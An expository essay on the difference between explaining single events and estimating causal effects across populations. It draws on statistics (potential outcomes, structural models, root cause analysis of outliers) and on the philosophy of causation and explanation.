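# Causal explanation of single events and causal effects estimated across populations

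## What are the two questions, and how do they differ?

Some causal claims concern one particular event, such as the claim that a certain drought caused a certain famine. Others concern what tends to happen across many cases, such as the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes. Philosophers call the first kind claims of token causation and the second kind claims of type causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives both examples. Statisticians and lawyers make much the same distinction under other names. It matters in practice because good evidence about what usually happens may not establish what happened in a particular case.

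Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the difference with an example. Ann has a headache and wonders whether taking aspirin will make it go away, which is a question about the effects of causes. If she takes the aspirin and the headache goes away, she may then ask whether the aspirin cured it. That is a question about the causes of effects. To help her, Dawid and colleagues imagine a very large randomized trial on people who respond to aspirin much as she does. In this trial, 30 percent of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12 percent of those who did not take it.

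While Ann is deciding, she can use these figures almost directly. If she takes the tablet, she has a 30 percent chance of recovery, and if she doesn't, 12 percent, so other things being equal she should take it. Once she has recovered, the figures are much less help. Some of the 30 percent might have got better without the tablet, and the trial does not show how many, or whether Ann is one of them.

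*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) sorts questions about an individual into four types: forecasting, backcasting, decision and attribution. Its example is a woman who took a cholesterol drug and developed diabetes.

A forecasting question is how likely Ann's headache is to go away now that she has taken aspirin. The answer is 30 percent, the share of similar people who recovered after taking the drug.

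Backcasting reasons from the outcome to the treatment. Ann's headache has gone; did she take aspirin? Answering this requires Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and a prior estimate of how likely she was to take aspirin. Suppose the chance was even. Then out of 200 people like Ann, 100 take aspirin and 30 of them recover, while 100 go without and 12 of them recover. Of the 42 who recover, 30 took aspirin, so the probability that Ann took it is about 71 percent. People have long described such calculations as finding "the probabilities of causes". Dawid and Musio object to the phrase because Ann could have taken aspirin and recovered for some other reason.

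In a decision question, Ann has not yet taken anything and must compare the chances of a future outcome under each choice. Outside a trial, people who take aspirin may have worse headaches than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the tablet with the effects of other differences between them. Statisticians call this confounding, and much of modern causal statistics is devoted to dealing with it.

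Attribution, the question of whether Ann's headache went away because she took aspirin, is odder than the other three cases. In those, someone is unsure about an event, either whether a recovery will happen or whether a tablet was taken. Ann knows that both events happened but not how they are related, and it is not obvious how to attach a probability to that. A forecast can be checked within a few hours, but waiting will never reveal whether the aspirin relieved her headache. Dawid and Musio think it problematic even to say what the question means.

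### Two outcomes for every person

The but-for test, which courts also use, is the usual way to define causation in a single case. Under this test, the aspirin caused the recovery if the headache would not have gone away without it. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces potential outcomes to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials and credits Donald Rubin with popularizing them in the 1970s.

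Let X be 1 if a person takes aspirin and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the headache goes within, say, two hours and 0 if it stays. Each person then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen with aspirin, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The individual effect is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

The average causal effect is the mean of that difference over a population. Because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, it has two forms:

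E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over everyone.

The effect of Ann's aspirin isn't definite until we specify what "without aspirin" means. She might have taken nothing, taken paracetamol, or gone to bed, and each alternative gives a different Y(0) and perhaps a different effect. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states the general principle that an effect is always relative to something else that could have been done.

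With a yes-or-no outcome only four patterns are possible. Here is one person of each.

| Person | With aspirin, Y(1) | Without aspirin, Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 (headache goes) | 0 (headache stays) | +1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Aspirin cures Ann's headache and prolongs Ben's, but the two effects cancel out in the bottom row, so anyone who saw only that row would think aspirin does nothing. Now suppose all four people take it. Ann and Carla have identical records, since both took aspirin and both recovered. Yet by the but-for test, the aspirin cured Ann and did nothing for Carla.

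Holland describes a 1935 dispute between Neyman and R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, about what it means to say that a treatment has no effect on crop yields. Fisher meant that it makes no difference to any plot of land, while Neyman meant that it makes no difference on average, and thought that what happened on single plots was "uninteresting and academic" so long as the averages agreed. For the four people in the table, the treatment has no effect in Neyman's sense but does have one in Fisher's. Neyman's view makes sense for a farmer choosing a fertilizer for the whole farm, but not for the owner of a ruined plot who wants to know what ruined it.

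### Why nobody can see an individual effect

Once Ann has taken the aspirin, nobody can observe her Y(0). More generally, nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit (a person, a plot, a machine), so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". He still thinks causal knowledge is possible, and he describes two ways around the problem, both of which depend on assumptions.

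Holland's "scientific solution" is to treat two occasions, or two units, as interchangeable. Someone who flicks a light switch up and down can justifiably feel sure of knowing both outcomes, provided that the lamp behaves the same from one minute to the next and earlier flicks have no lasting effect. Ann could try something similar by taking aspirin for this headache and nothing for the next. But she would have to assume that the two headaches were alike and that the first tablet had no lasting effect, and headaches vary more than lamps do. Holland thinks careful work can make such assumptions plausible, but never certain.

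The statistical solution is to give up on the single unit and estimate the average. The obstacle is that researchers see Y(1) only among people who took aspirin, and those people may differ from everyone else. Randomization removes it. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, then who takes it has nothing to do with anyone's potential outcomes, and the takers are a fair sample of the whole population as regards Y(1). So the average outcome among the takers estimates E[Y(1)], the average among the rest estimates E[Y(0)], and subtracting one from the other gives the average causal effect:

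E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

We can check this by hand with the four people in the table. There are six ways to pick two of them to take aspirin. In two of these, takers and non-takers recover at the same rate. In two others the takers' recovery rate is 50 percentage points higher, and in the last two it is 50 points lower. The average difference across all six is zero, which is the true average causal effect. A real trial picks its aspirin takers only once, but with thousands of people the difference it finds will be close to the true effect.

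In a large trial on a population with equal numbers of Anns, Bens, Carlas and Devs, half of the aspirin group and half of the control group would recover. The same would happen in a population of half Carlas and half Devs, where aspirin makes no difference to anybody. A bigger trial of the same design would not help to tell these populations apart, because the results depend only on the average recovery rates with and without aspirin, which are the same in both. Randomization makes the groups comparable, but it does not reveal anyone's missing outcome or how many people the drug affected.

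The same holds for the trial that Dawid and colleagues imagine, where the average causal effect is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 but each individual effect can only be 1, 0 or −1. Holland points out that an average does apply to each unit if the effect is the same for all of them, and that researchers can partly check this by comparing averages across subgroups. When effects vary widely and researchers care about one unit, he writes, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". For Ann after her recovery, the trial can at best give a range for the probability of causation (the chance that someone who took aspirin and recovered would not have recovered without it).

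### The same idea in equations

A structural causal model, the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, reaches potential outcomes by way of equations that fix each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Two equations are enough for a simple version of Ann's case:

X = T

Y = max(A × X, B)

T is 1 if Ann has tablets in the house, A is 1 if her headache is of a sort that aspirin relieves, and B is 1 if it will fade by itself. She takes aspirin if she has some (X = T), and the headache goes if it fades anyway or if she takes aspirin and the aspirin works (Y = 1 if B = 1 or X = A = 1). To find out what would happen without the drug, we replace the first equation with X = 0 and keep the second, which gives Y = B. For a decision, Ann would average this over the values of B found among people like her. For attribution, she has to keep A and B at their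 actual values that day, and the answer is then exact, since the aspirin cured her if and only if B was 0. But nobody observed B. The equations also assume that aspirin never keeps a headache going, which rules out anyone like Ben, and whoever writes them down has to defend that assumption.

Most writers on causal statistics use this machinery for both questions. Dawid and Musio think that is a mistake. They would say that Ann's decision needed only two forecasts, and that the idea that she has a pair of outcomes, one of which can never be observed, adds nothing. It may do harm, because people tend to assume that any quantity they can write in the notation must mean something. Dawid and Musio seem to be right about the decision, since comparing 30 percent with 12 percent involved no individual effect. But they accept that something like this pair of outcomes is unavoidable for attribution,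 because that question is about what would have happened if Ann had not taken the tablet.

### Three vocabularies

Dawid and Musio match the terms of the different fields roughly as follows.

| Field | What does this exposure do? | What caused this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | type causation (also general causation) | token causation (also singular or actual causation) |
| Statistics | effects of causes | causes of effects |
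| Law | general causation | specific causation |

The match is not perfect. In law, general causation is the question of whether an exposure can cause a disease at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's disease. The court in the American litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor addressed them in turn. Effects of causes can concern a single person, as when Ann is making up her mind, whereas a claim of type causation is never about Ann in particular. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are two causal relations at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a claim such as "drowsy driving causes crashes" just generalizes over particular crashes.

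A question about the causes of effects can also be about a whole population. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) classifies the claim that social media caused the decline in a generation of teenagers' mental health as this kind of question, because it attributes something that has already happened to a particular cause. Randomized trials measure the effects of causes, so a trial of social media use does not settle that claim directly. The author knows of no formal method for attributing such a trend to a cause and suggests that informal assessment may be the best available for now.

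The statistical names go back to 1843, when the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* that an inquirer can look either for the effects of a given cause or for the causes of a given effect. The inquirer could learn what the arrow poison urali does by giving it to animals, or could start from wounds that always proved fatal and try to find out why. Mill argued that only the first route allows experiment, because people can produce a cause and watch what follows but can produce an effect only through its causes. Modern authors credit him with the distinction, which is a little generous, because he had in mind two routes to the same general law. He wanted to know why such wounds are always fatal, rather than what killed one particular man.

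Holland considered both questions in 1986 and argued that theory should start from the effects of causes. He accepted that looking for causes was worthwhile science, but he objected that the answer kept changing. Bacteria are thought to cause a disease until someone finds that the real cause is the toxins they produce, then that it is certain chemical reactions, and so on without end. The effect of a given cause has an exact definition, even if it is hard to measure. This argument is a good reason to distrust the open question "what is the cause of this?", but it is weaker against Ann's question, which already names the aspirin. A chemist's explanation of how aspirin relieves pain would add detail, but it would still be either true or false that her headache would have gone without the tablet.

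## When does a surprising event call for a causal explanation?

Holland distrusted the open question "what is the cause of this?" because the answers to it never end. People still ask it, but only when something happens that they did not expect, such as a bridge collapse. What they expected strongly influences which answers will satisfy them.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word abduction for the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* sets out his pattern. Someone observes a surprising fact that would be unremarkable if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a town that normally has two cases of some cancer in a decade has eight. If the town's well contained a carcinogen, eight cases would be no surprise,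 so somebody should test the well.

Peirce concludes only that there is reason to suspect the well, and many other hypotheses would also make eight cases unremarkable. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that somebody must have thought of the well before the reasoning can start, so Peirce's pattern does not explain how people come up with hypotheses.

Whether a fact explains an event also depends on what the person asking already knows. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. His years of work in asbestos manufacturing may explain the cancer to someone who did not know about them, but not to someone who did and still finds the illness puzzling. Whether the asbestos caused his cancer, however, does not depend on what either person knows.

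### Why this rather than that?

A surprised person usually has an alternative in mind. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a "why" question is incomplete until we know what the alternatives are. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. For the town, the question is why there were eight cases rather than the usual two. An account of how cells turn cancerous doesn't answer that question, because it applies to the two patients in an ordinary decade as well as to these eight.

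In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. His example is paresis, a paralysis that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, the syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, even though most people with syphilis never do. It does not explain why Jones rather than some other patient with syphilis developed it.

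In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that lawyers and ordinary people tend to single out either a deliberate human act or an abnormal condition as "the" cause, and that what is abnormal depends on the comparison. A peasant may blame a famine on the drought, because in other years it rained, while a world food authority may blame the government for failing to build up reserves, because other countries have droughts without famines. Nobody blames a house fire on oxygen, but people might well name it as the cause of a fire in a factory that takes care to keep oxygen out. In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this idea into a model of everyday judgment. For example, if a student fails an exam, people look for something unusual about the student if everyone else passed, but look at the exam if everyone failed.

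Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, tries to capture the difference between matches and oxygen with a number. He calls it the probability of sufficiency, and it is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome in a situation where both are absent:

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Striking a match in a room with no fire would start one whenever there was oxygen, which is nearly always. Letting oxygen into a room that had none would start a fire only if somebody happened to be striking a match, which is rare. So the match scores close to 1 and the oxygen close to 0, although the fire needed both. In a factory where sparks fly all day and oxygen is rare, the scores would be reversed.

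Abnormality helps people choose among an event's causes. Oxygen is normal in a house, but it passes the but-for test for a fire just as the match does. "Abnormal" also doesn't always mean statistically unusual. If governments regularly neglect their grain reserves, the neglect is not unusual, but people may still pick it out as a cause because a government ought to do better.

### A cancer cluster and its possible explanations

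Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, distinguish forward causal questions, about what happens if we do something, from reverse causal questions, about why something happened. They consider reverse questions useful, although some researchers have dismissed the search for causes as "cocktail party chatter". In their view, a reverse question points to a fault in a model, because the data differ from what somebody expected, perhaps without ever stating it. They recommend checking the model and thinking of better ones. Each better model raises forward questions that researchers can study in the usual ways.

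People ask why members of Congress running for reelection raise so much more money than their challengers. Anyone who finds this puzzling is implicitly comparing the figures with a model in which all candidates raise about the same amount. A researcher might then adjust that model for the quality of the candidates, measured by things like previous elected office. If a large gap remains, the improved model doesn't account for it either, and the gap still needs explaining.

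Their main example is a map that shows an unexpected number of cancers in one small place. Let Y be whether a person developed cancer, W the characteristics that researchers already expect to matter, such as age, and Z where the person lives. The researchers begin by assuming that location makes no difference among people who are alike in W:

Y ⊥ Z | W

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". A cluster is evidence against this assumption, because people of the same age seem to get more cancer in this place than elsewhere. Gelman and Imbens describe two ways to fix the model, but say it may not need fixing.

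One repair is to find a carcinogenic agent, X, that is more common in the area, such as a chemical in the water. In that case

Y(x) ⊥ Z | W for every level of exposure x

which means that if everybody had the same exposure, location would no longer matter. The other is to find an attribute, V, that the researchers left out. Perhaps many people in the area share a genetic background that makes them more susceptible. Then

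Y ⊥ Z | W, V

and the difference between places disappears once researchers compare people with the same background. Both repairs account for the pattern, but only the agent gives a health department something to remove.

The cluster may also be a coincidence. Imagine a country with 10,000 areas, two expected cases in each, and no local cause of cancer anywhere. If cases occur independently, the count in each area follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and

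P(8 or more cases) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011

Eight or more cases would be striking in a single town chosen before anyone saw the counts. But across 10,000 areas, about 11 will have that many by chance alone, and the residents of each will want to know why. It would be more surprising if no area had eight or more cases, which has a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

This calculation does not rule out a local cause in any particular town. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 areas have a polluted well, which raises the expected number of cases to eight in each. Five or six of the ten will then reach eight cases, and so will about 11 of the other areas. Roughly a third of the clusters will therefore have a local cause, but we can't identify them from the counts alone. Counts from the next decade would help a great deal, because the chance clusters would fall back to about two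 cases each while the polluted areas would average eight again.

Gelman and Imbens allow that a reverse causal question may have more than one right answer, even for someone with all the data. For example, taller people earn more, which is odd if pay depends on productivity. One researcher may explain it by childhood nutrition, which affects both height and productivity, and another by adult health. Both could be right, and which answer is more useful depends on the purpose. Holland disliked such questions for a similar reason, but Gelman and Imbens conclude only that they are a starting point for research.

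### Finding a suspect and judging one

Searching for an unknown cause is a different task from judging a named one, though people often confuse the two. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Gelman gave the example of the twentieth-century rise in lung cancer. Asking what caused the rise is a reverse question, with no fixed list of answers. Once somebody suspects smoking, researchers can study the forward question of what smoking does to people. In *Causality and Statistical Learning*, Gelman (2010) had already judged that reverse questions motivate perhaps most of social science, while forward questions are narrower but easier to answer.

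Gelman and Imbens count judging a named cause as forward inference even when the event is in the past, so Ann's question about her aspirin would be a forward question. Dawid and Musio treat it as the standard example of a question about the causes of effects. The two views do not really conflict, because Gelman and Imbens use Mill's phrase "causes of effects" for the open search for causes, while Dawid and Musio use it for judging whether a particular exposure caused the outcome in an individual case.

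The aspirin trial could give only a range as an answer to Ann's question, although calling the question "forward" may suggest that the usual tools will answer it. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, expects only a range for most such questions, and he distinguishes them from open ones like why the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs (association, intervention and counterfactuals), and Imbens would have liked a fourth for "why" questions.

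A commenter on Gelman's blog raised a good objection to the idea that "why" questions reveal a faulty model. A person who asks why their car alarm is going off may understand car alarms perfectly well and just not know whether someone is jumping on the car. The commenter was criticizing the paper's example of a company whose sales suddenly drop. Its executives already know that late coupons would hurt sales, but they don't know that the coupons went out late. Gelman replied that the business case was not so simple, because there were many possible explanations. Still, the objection seems right about many everyday inquiries into single events. A mechanic with a stalled car understands engines well enough, knows what can go wrong with them, and only has to find out what went wrong this time.

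### Answering "why" from a structural model

Pearl thinks that we can use mathematics to answer many questions about the causes of particular events, provided that we start from a structural causal model. He defended this view after Gelman reviewed *The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie. The publisher had advertised that scientists could now answer such questions as whether a drug cured an illness. Gelman objected that scientists had been answering them long before Pearl's work. In *More on Gelman's views of causal inference*, Pearl (2019) replied that they had done so by trial and error, not by mathematical analysis.

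He also objects to the rule, common among users of potential outcomes, that a cause must be something an experimenter could manipulate. He argues that the rule, taken strictly, would stop us from asking whether oxygen caused a fire. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, adds that the founders of econometrics would have written earthquake damage as a function of the earthquake's intensity without worrying whether anyone could manipulate earthquakes.

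Imbens questions where the causal model comes from. He reads *The Book of Why* as promising answers "if you tell me how the world works", which is what someone looking at a cancer map is unsure about. Pearl's approach does suit an engineer who has a plan of the system, and a group of Amazon researchers has turned it into a working procedure.

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, divide the responsibility for an unusual value of one variable among that variable and those upstream of it. They assume that they already have a structural causal model of the system, with no loops, that they can work out the values of its background factors, which they call noise terms, from the observed data, and that the root causes are among the variables they have listed.

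They tried the method on floods at New Jumbles Rock, a measuring station in England just below the meeting point of three rivers. Each river has its own station upstream, so the equation is simple:

flow at New Jumbles Rock = Hodder Place + Henthorn + Whalley Weir + N

The noise term N is the water that joins the river between the upstream stations and New Jumbles Rock. Its daily value is the flow at New Jumbles Rock minus the total flow at the upstream stations. Daily readings from 2010 to 2018 were the baseline. On four days in March 2019, flows were at least three standard deviations above the mean.

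The researchers first score how surprising each day was:

S = −log P(a flow at least this extreme)

With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-thousand day scores about 6.9. The method then estimates what would have happened if one part of the system, such as the flow at Hodder Place, had behaved normally. It replaces that flow with random draws from its usual range, keeps the other terms at that day's values, and calculates how often the total would still be at least as extreme. If this happens 5 percent of the time, Hodder Place contributes log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, to the score. Replacing the other terms too returns the probability to one in a thousand, so those terms share the remaining 3.9.

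Hodder Place's contribution to the score can depend on whether it is replaced first or last, so the method averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players, and it guarantees the contributions add up to the score. In the actual data, high flows upstream accounted for most of the score on the four days, and for nearly all of it on March 16.

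By the same arithmetic, a lit match explains a fire far better than oxygen does, as it should. When an event needs several independent conditions at once, each condition contributes −log p to the event's surprise, where p is the condition's probability. If a room has oxygen 99.9 percent of the time and a lit match 0.1 percent of the time, the match contributes 6.9 and the oxygen 0.001. Budhathoki and colleagues conclude that only rare events can explain a rare event. They note that something that happens every week cannot explain a sudden stock market crash.

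To test the method where they knew the right answers, they generated 1,000 random causal systems and produced ten outliers in each by disturbing between one and five variables. They compared their rankings of the likely causes with those of a naive rule that ranks variables by how unusual each looks on its own. With the correct causal graph, their method did better. It got worse as they deleted 10, 20 and then 40 percent of the graph's arrows, though it never did worse than the naive rule. They warn against relying on that result, because a model with the wrong kind of equations could fail badly.

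The river study also shows which "why" questions the method can answer. The method traces the flood to the rivers upstream, but it cannot explain why they were high, because rainfall is not in the equation. If N had been unusually large, the researchers would have known that extra water was coming in near New Jumbles Rock, but not from where. On the cancer map, the method could identify a polluted well only if the well were already in the model. The method can therefore handle the car alarm and the stalled engine, but people still have to do Gelman and Imbens's search for new variables.

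Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* assumes that the links between variables stay the same when the outlier occurs, whereas *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows a changed link to be the root cause. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, address another problem, that the method needs accurate equations for extreme values, where there is least data. They avoid this problem in systems with a single root cause and no more than one path between any two variables. They prove that in such systems a mildly unusual event is unlikely to cause a much more unusual one, so an investigator without a causal graph has good reason to suspect the variable with the most extreme score. This is much like the naive rule that performed worse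 in the simulations, but those allowed up to five root causes at once.

Other recent papers cover systems with feedback loops (*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, 2025) and causes that act after a delay (*Causal explanations of outliers in systems with lagged time-dependencies*, 2026). *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) covers both measurement errors and real changes in how a system works. Anyone investigating the town with eight cancers should also check for measurement errors, since a registry that counted some patients twice could produce a cluster without any excess cases.

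## Can something cause one event without generally causing events of that kind?

Something can cause an event even though it normally makes such events less likely, and a well-established cause can be present and have no effect. Investigators who suspect a cause usually, and sensibly, ask whether things of that kind tend to produce such outcomes, but the answer can mislead them about a particular case.

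Suppose a golfer hits a good putt and a squirrel kicks the ball as it rolls towards the hole. The kick makes the ball much less likely to go in, but after a few lucky bounces it goes in anyway. The philosophers Sober and Papineau disagree about this case in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*. Sober says the kick caused the ball to go in, although kicks of that sort don't generally put balls into holes. He contrasts it with an example of Nancy Cartwright's, in which someone sprays a healthy plant with defoliant and the plant survives. Like the kick, the spray made the outcome less likely, but nobody would say that the spray caused the plant to survive.

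If the two cases have the same pattern of probabilities and only one of them contains a cause, then we can't work out what caused what from probabilities alone. Sober draws this conclusion cautiously, since a closer look at the cases might reveal a difference in the probabilities. Asking whether energy passed from one thing to the other doesn't help either, because it did in both cases.

Papineau thinks the ball went in despite the kick, not because of it, just as a thin man who was a fat child is thin despite his early fatness. He suspects that people who side with Sober are imagining extra details, such as the exact angle and force of the kick and the position of everything the ball hit. Given those details, the ball may have been almost certain to drop.

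The but-for test also counts against calling the kick a cause, because a good putt would probably have gone in without it. In *Singular and General Causal Relations*, Glennan (2011) suggests that people have two ideas of a cause, one as something that produces an effect and the other as something that makes a difference to whether the effect happens. In a firing squad, one soldier's bullet may produce the prisoner's death but make no difference to it, since the other bullets would have killed him anyway. A driver who fails to brake makes a difference to whether there is a collision, but the car's momentum produces it. The kick was part of the process that took the ball to the hole, so it counts as a cause in the first sense, but it did not improve the ball's chances of going in. In this respect it resembles preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have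 produced.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which you reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet. Reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets, but this time it did, and the carpet would otherwise have stayed clean.

### A risk factor that did nothing

Sober uses a probabilistic definition of type causation. Divide a population into groups whose members are alike in every other relevant respect, such as diet and exercise, and call the groups B₁, B₂ and so on. Smoking causes heart attacks in that population if and only if

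P(heart attack | smoking, Bᵢ) > P(heart attack | no smoking, Bᵢ) for every group Bᵢ

Suppose Harry smokes and has a heart attack. Even if the inequality holds, smoking may have raised his risk while something else caused the attack. Smoking could also have caused his heart attack even if the inequality fails. If smoking harmed some people and protected others, it would not be a cause in the whole population by this definition, but Harry might be one of the people it harmed.

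Papineau prefers a weaker definition, under which smoking needs to raise the risk in at least one group and on average across all of them. He points out that a randomized trial or a good survey can usually establish only this, because there are nearly always relevant factors that the researchers don't know about. Suppose such studies have shown that both smoking and high cholesterol cause heart attacks. If Harry smoked, had high cholesterol and had a heart attack, it may still have been due to the smoking, the cholesterol, both or neither, depending on what sort of person he was.

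Sober and Papineau disagree about what would settle the matter. For Papineau, if we knew how much smoking raised the risk of a heart attack in Harry's exact circumstances, the only remaining question would be what happened between the smoking and the attack. Sober thinks the actual connection between the two events is a further fact, which no set of probabilities can define. Their disagreement makes less difference to an investigator than it might seem. If smoking works through spasms of the coronary arteries and cholesterol through blood clots, as Papineau supposes for the sake of argument, both philosophers would want to know whether Harry had a clot.

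### Does one sort of claim rest on the other?

The squirrel and Harry's heart attack bear on an older dispute about whether token or type causation is more basic. Hausman (2010), in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, argues that only events can be causes. Smoking in general is not an event, so "smoking causes cancer" must be a generalization about particular people whose smoking gave them cancer. This can be true even if most smokers never get cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it.

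The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever drunk one, so there are no particular deaths for this claim to generalize over. He concluded that there are two kinds of causation, neither more basic than the other, and Sober also thinks that neither can be reduced to the other. Glennan answers a similar example, about eating a kilogram of uranium, by saying that the generalization covers what would happen as well as what has happened. Any particular person who ate the uranium would die from it.

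This saves Hausman's view from the objection, but it raises the question of what makes the claim about Emily true. The obvious answer is that human bodies and uranium generally behave in certain ways, which seems to reintroduce general causation. Glennan recognizes this difficulty and tries to resolve it with an account of mechanisms, in which the claim is true because of how the parts of a particular system interact.

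David Hume took the opposite view from Hausman. He held that one billiard ball makes another move only because events like the first are regularly followed by events like the second. He believed this partly because nobody can perceive a necessary connection between two events in a single case. As Glennan recounts, C. J. Ducasse replied in 1926 that Hume was looking for the wrong thing. When two people sit side by side, we can see that one is beside the other without seeing a third object called "besideness". Ducasse thought we can observe causation in much the same way, by noticing that one change was the only one to occur just before another and close to it.

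Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that children learn to see things being pushed, scraped and knocked over as they learn the words for them, and that seeing these things is already seeing causation. She thought that an effect comes from its cause even if nothing similar ever happens again. Glennan illustrates the point with the Greek myth in which Athena springs from Zeus's head after Hephaestus splits it with an axe. The story is false, but the fact that axes do not generally produce children is not enough to prove it false.

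Donald Davidson took a position between Hume's and Ducasse's. He agreed with Ducasse that people can know that one event caused another without knowing any law that connects them. But he held that if one event caused another, such a law must exist, even if nobody has discovered it. On this view, some law must connect the stain on the carpet to its cause, but it need not be a law about reaching for cigarettes.

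These are mostly views about what causation is, and they leave open how anyone finds out what caused a given event. Glennan notes that people misjudge causes at magic shows, and that doctors often infer an infection from its symptoms without having seen the patient catch it. He also reports Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's argument that a doctor doing an autopsy can conclude that a heart attack killed someone only with evidence of a biological mechanism that leads from heart attacks to death, and evidence that the heart attack made a difference. Both kinds of evidence depend heavily on medical knowledge gained from other patients.

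One can accept this and still think that token causation comes first. In *From Type to Token*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) agree with Tudor Baetu's 2025 argument that knowledge of single causes depends on comparisons between populations. But they add that a treatment's effect on one person is a fact about that person, and that we need the population only to discover it.

Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, build a general causal diagram from token causes, which are causes of single events. They draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer if there is at least one physically possible case in which someone's smoking gives them lung cancer. The diagram is much the same whichever theory of token causation they start from, because it leaves out the details on which those theories disagree. But those details are needed to work out what caused a particular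 cancer. With probabilities added, the diagram can be used to predict how the rate of lung cancer would change if people smoked less, but not to tell whether one smoker's cancer came from smoking without further assumptions.

### Explaining an event that was unlikely to happen

Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century, thought that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. An explanation must cite at least one general law that, together with the facts of the case, makes the event certain or highly probable. For example, we can explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection by citing the fact that he was given penicillin and the generalization that almost everyone treated with penicillin recovers. If Hempel is right, events that remain unlikely given everything relevant have no explanation.

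Scriven's counterexample was paresis, the condition in Lipton's example. Only untreated syphilis leads to paresis, and it rarely does, so a doctor who knew that a patient had syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis. Yet if the patient does get paresis, the syphilis seems to explain it.

Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's win by saying that he had bought a ticket. This reply works if we ask why he won rather than another ticket holder, but it fails if we ask why he won rather than a neighbour without a ticket. Lipton's question about Jones and Smith is like the second question.

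Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, proposed that an explanation should cite facts that make a difference to an event's probability, whether or not they make the event likely. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Untreated syphilis does explain paresis on this account, because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to something small. Doctors could give a better explanation if they discovered what distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from the rest, but citing syphilis is already a genuine explanation.

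In physics, there may be nothing more to discover about why a particular event happened. Salmon imagines an alloy of uranium and lead in which a single atom decays during a certain minute. Knowing that the atom was uranium helps explain the decay, because the lead in the alloy is stable. But according to physics, nothing distinguishes a uranium atom that is about to decay from one that will last another billion years.

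Salmon even allows that an explanation can lower the probability of the event it explains. Suppose a game uses two biased pennies equally often, one landing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so the overall chance of heads is 50 percent. If the second penny lands heads, the fact that it was used is relevant to how the result came about, even though it lowers the chance of heads to 10 percent. By this standard, the defoliant would belong in a full account of the plant's survival. But it would be odd to call it a cause of the survival, so a fact can be relevant to an event in Salmon's sense without causing it.

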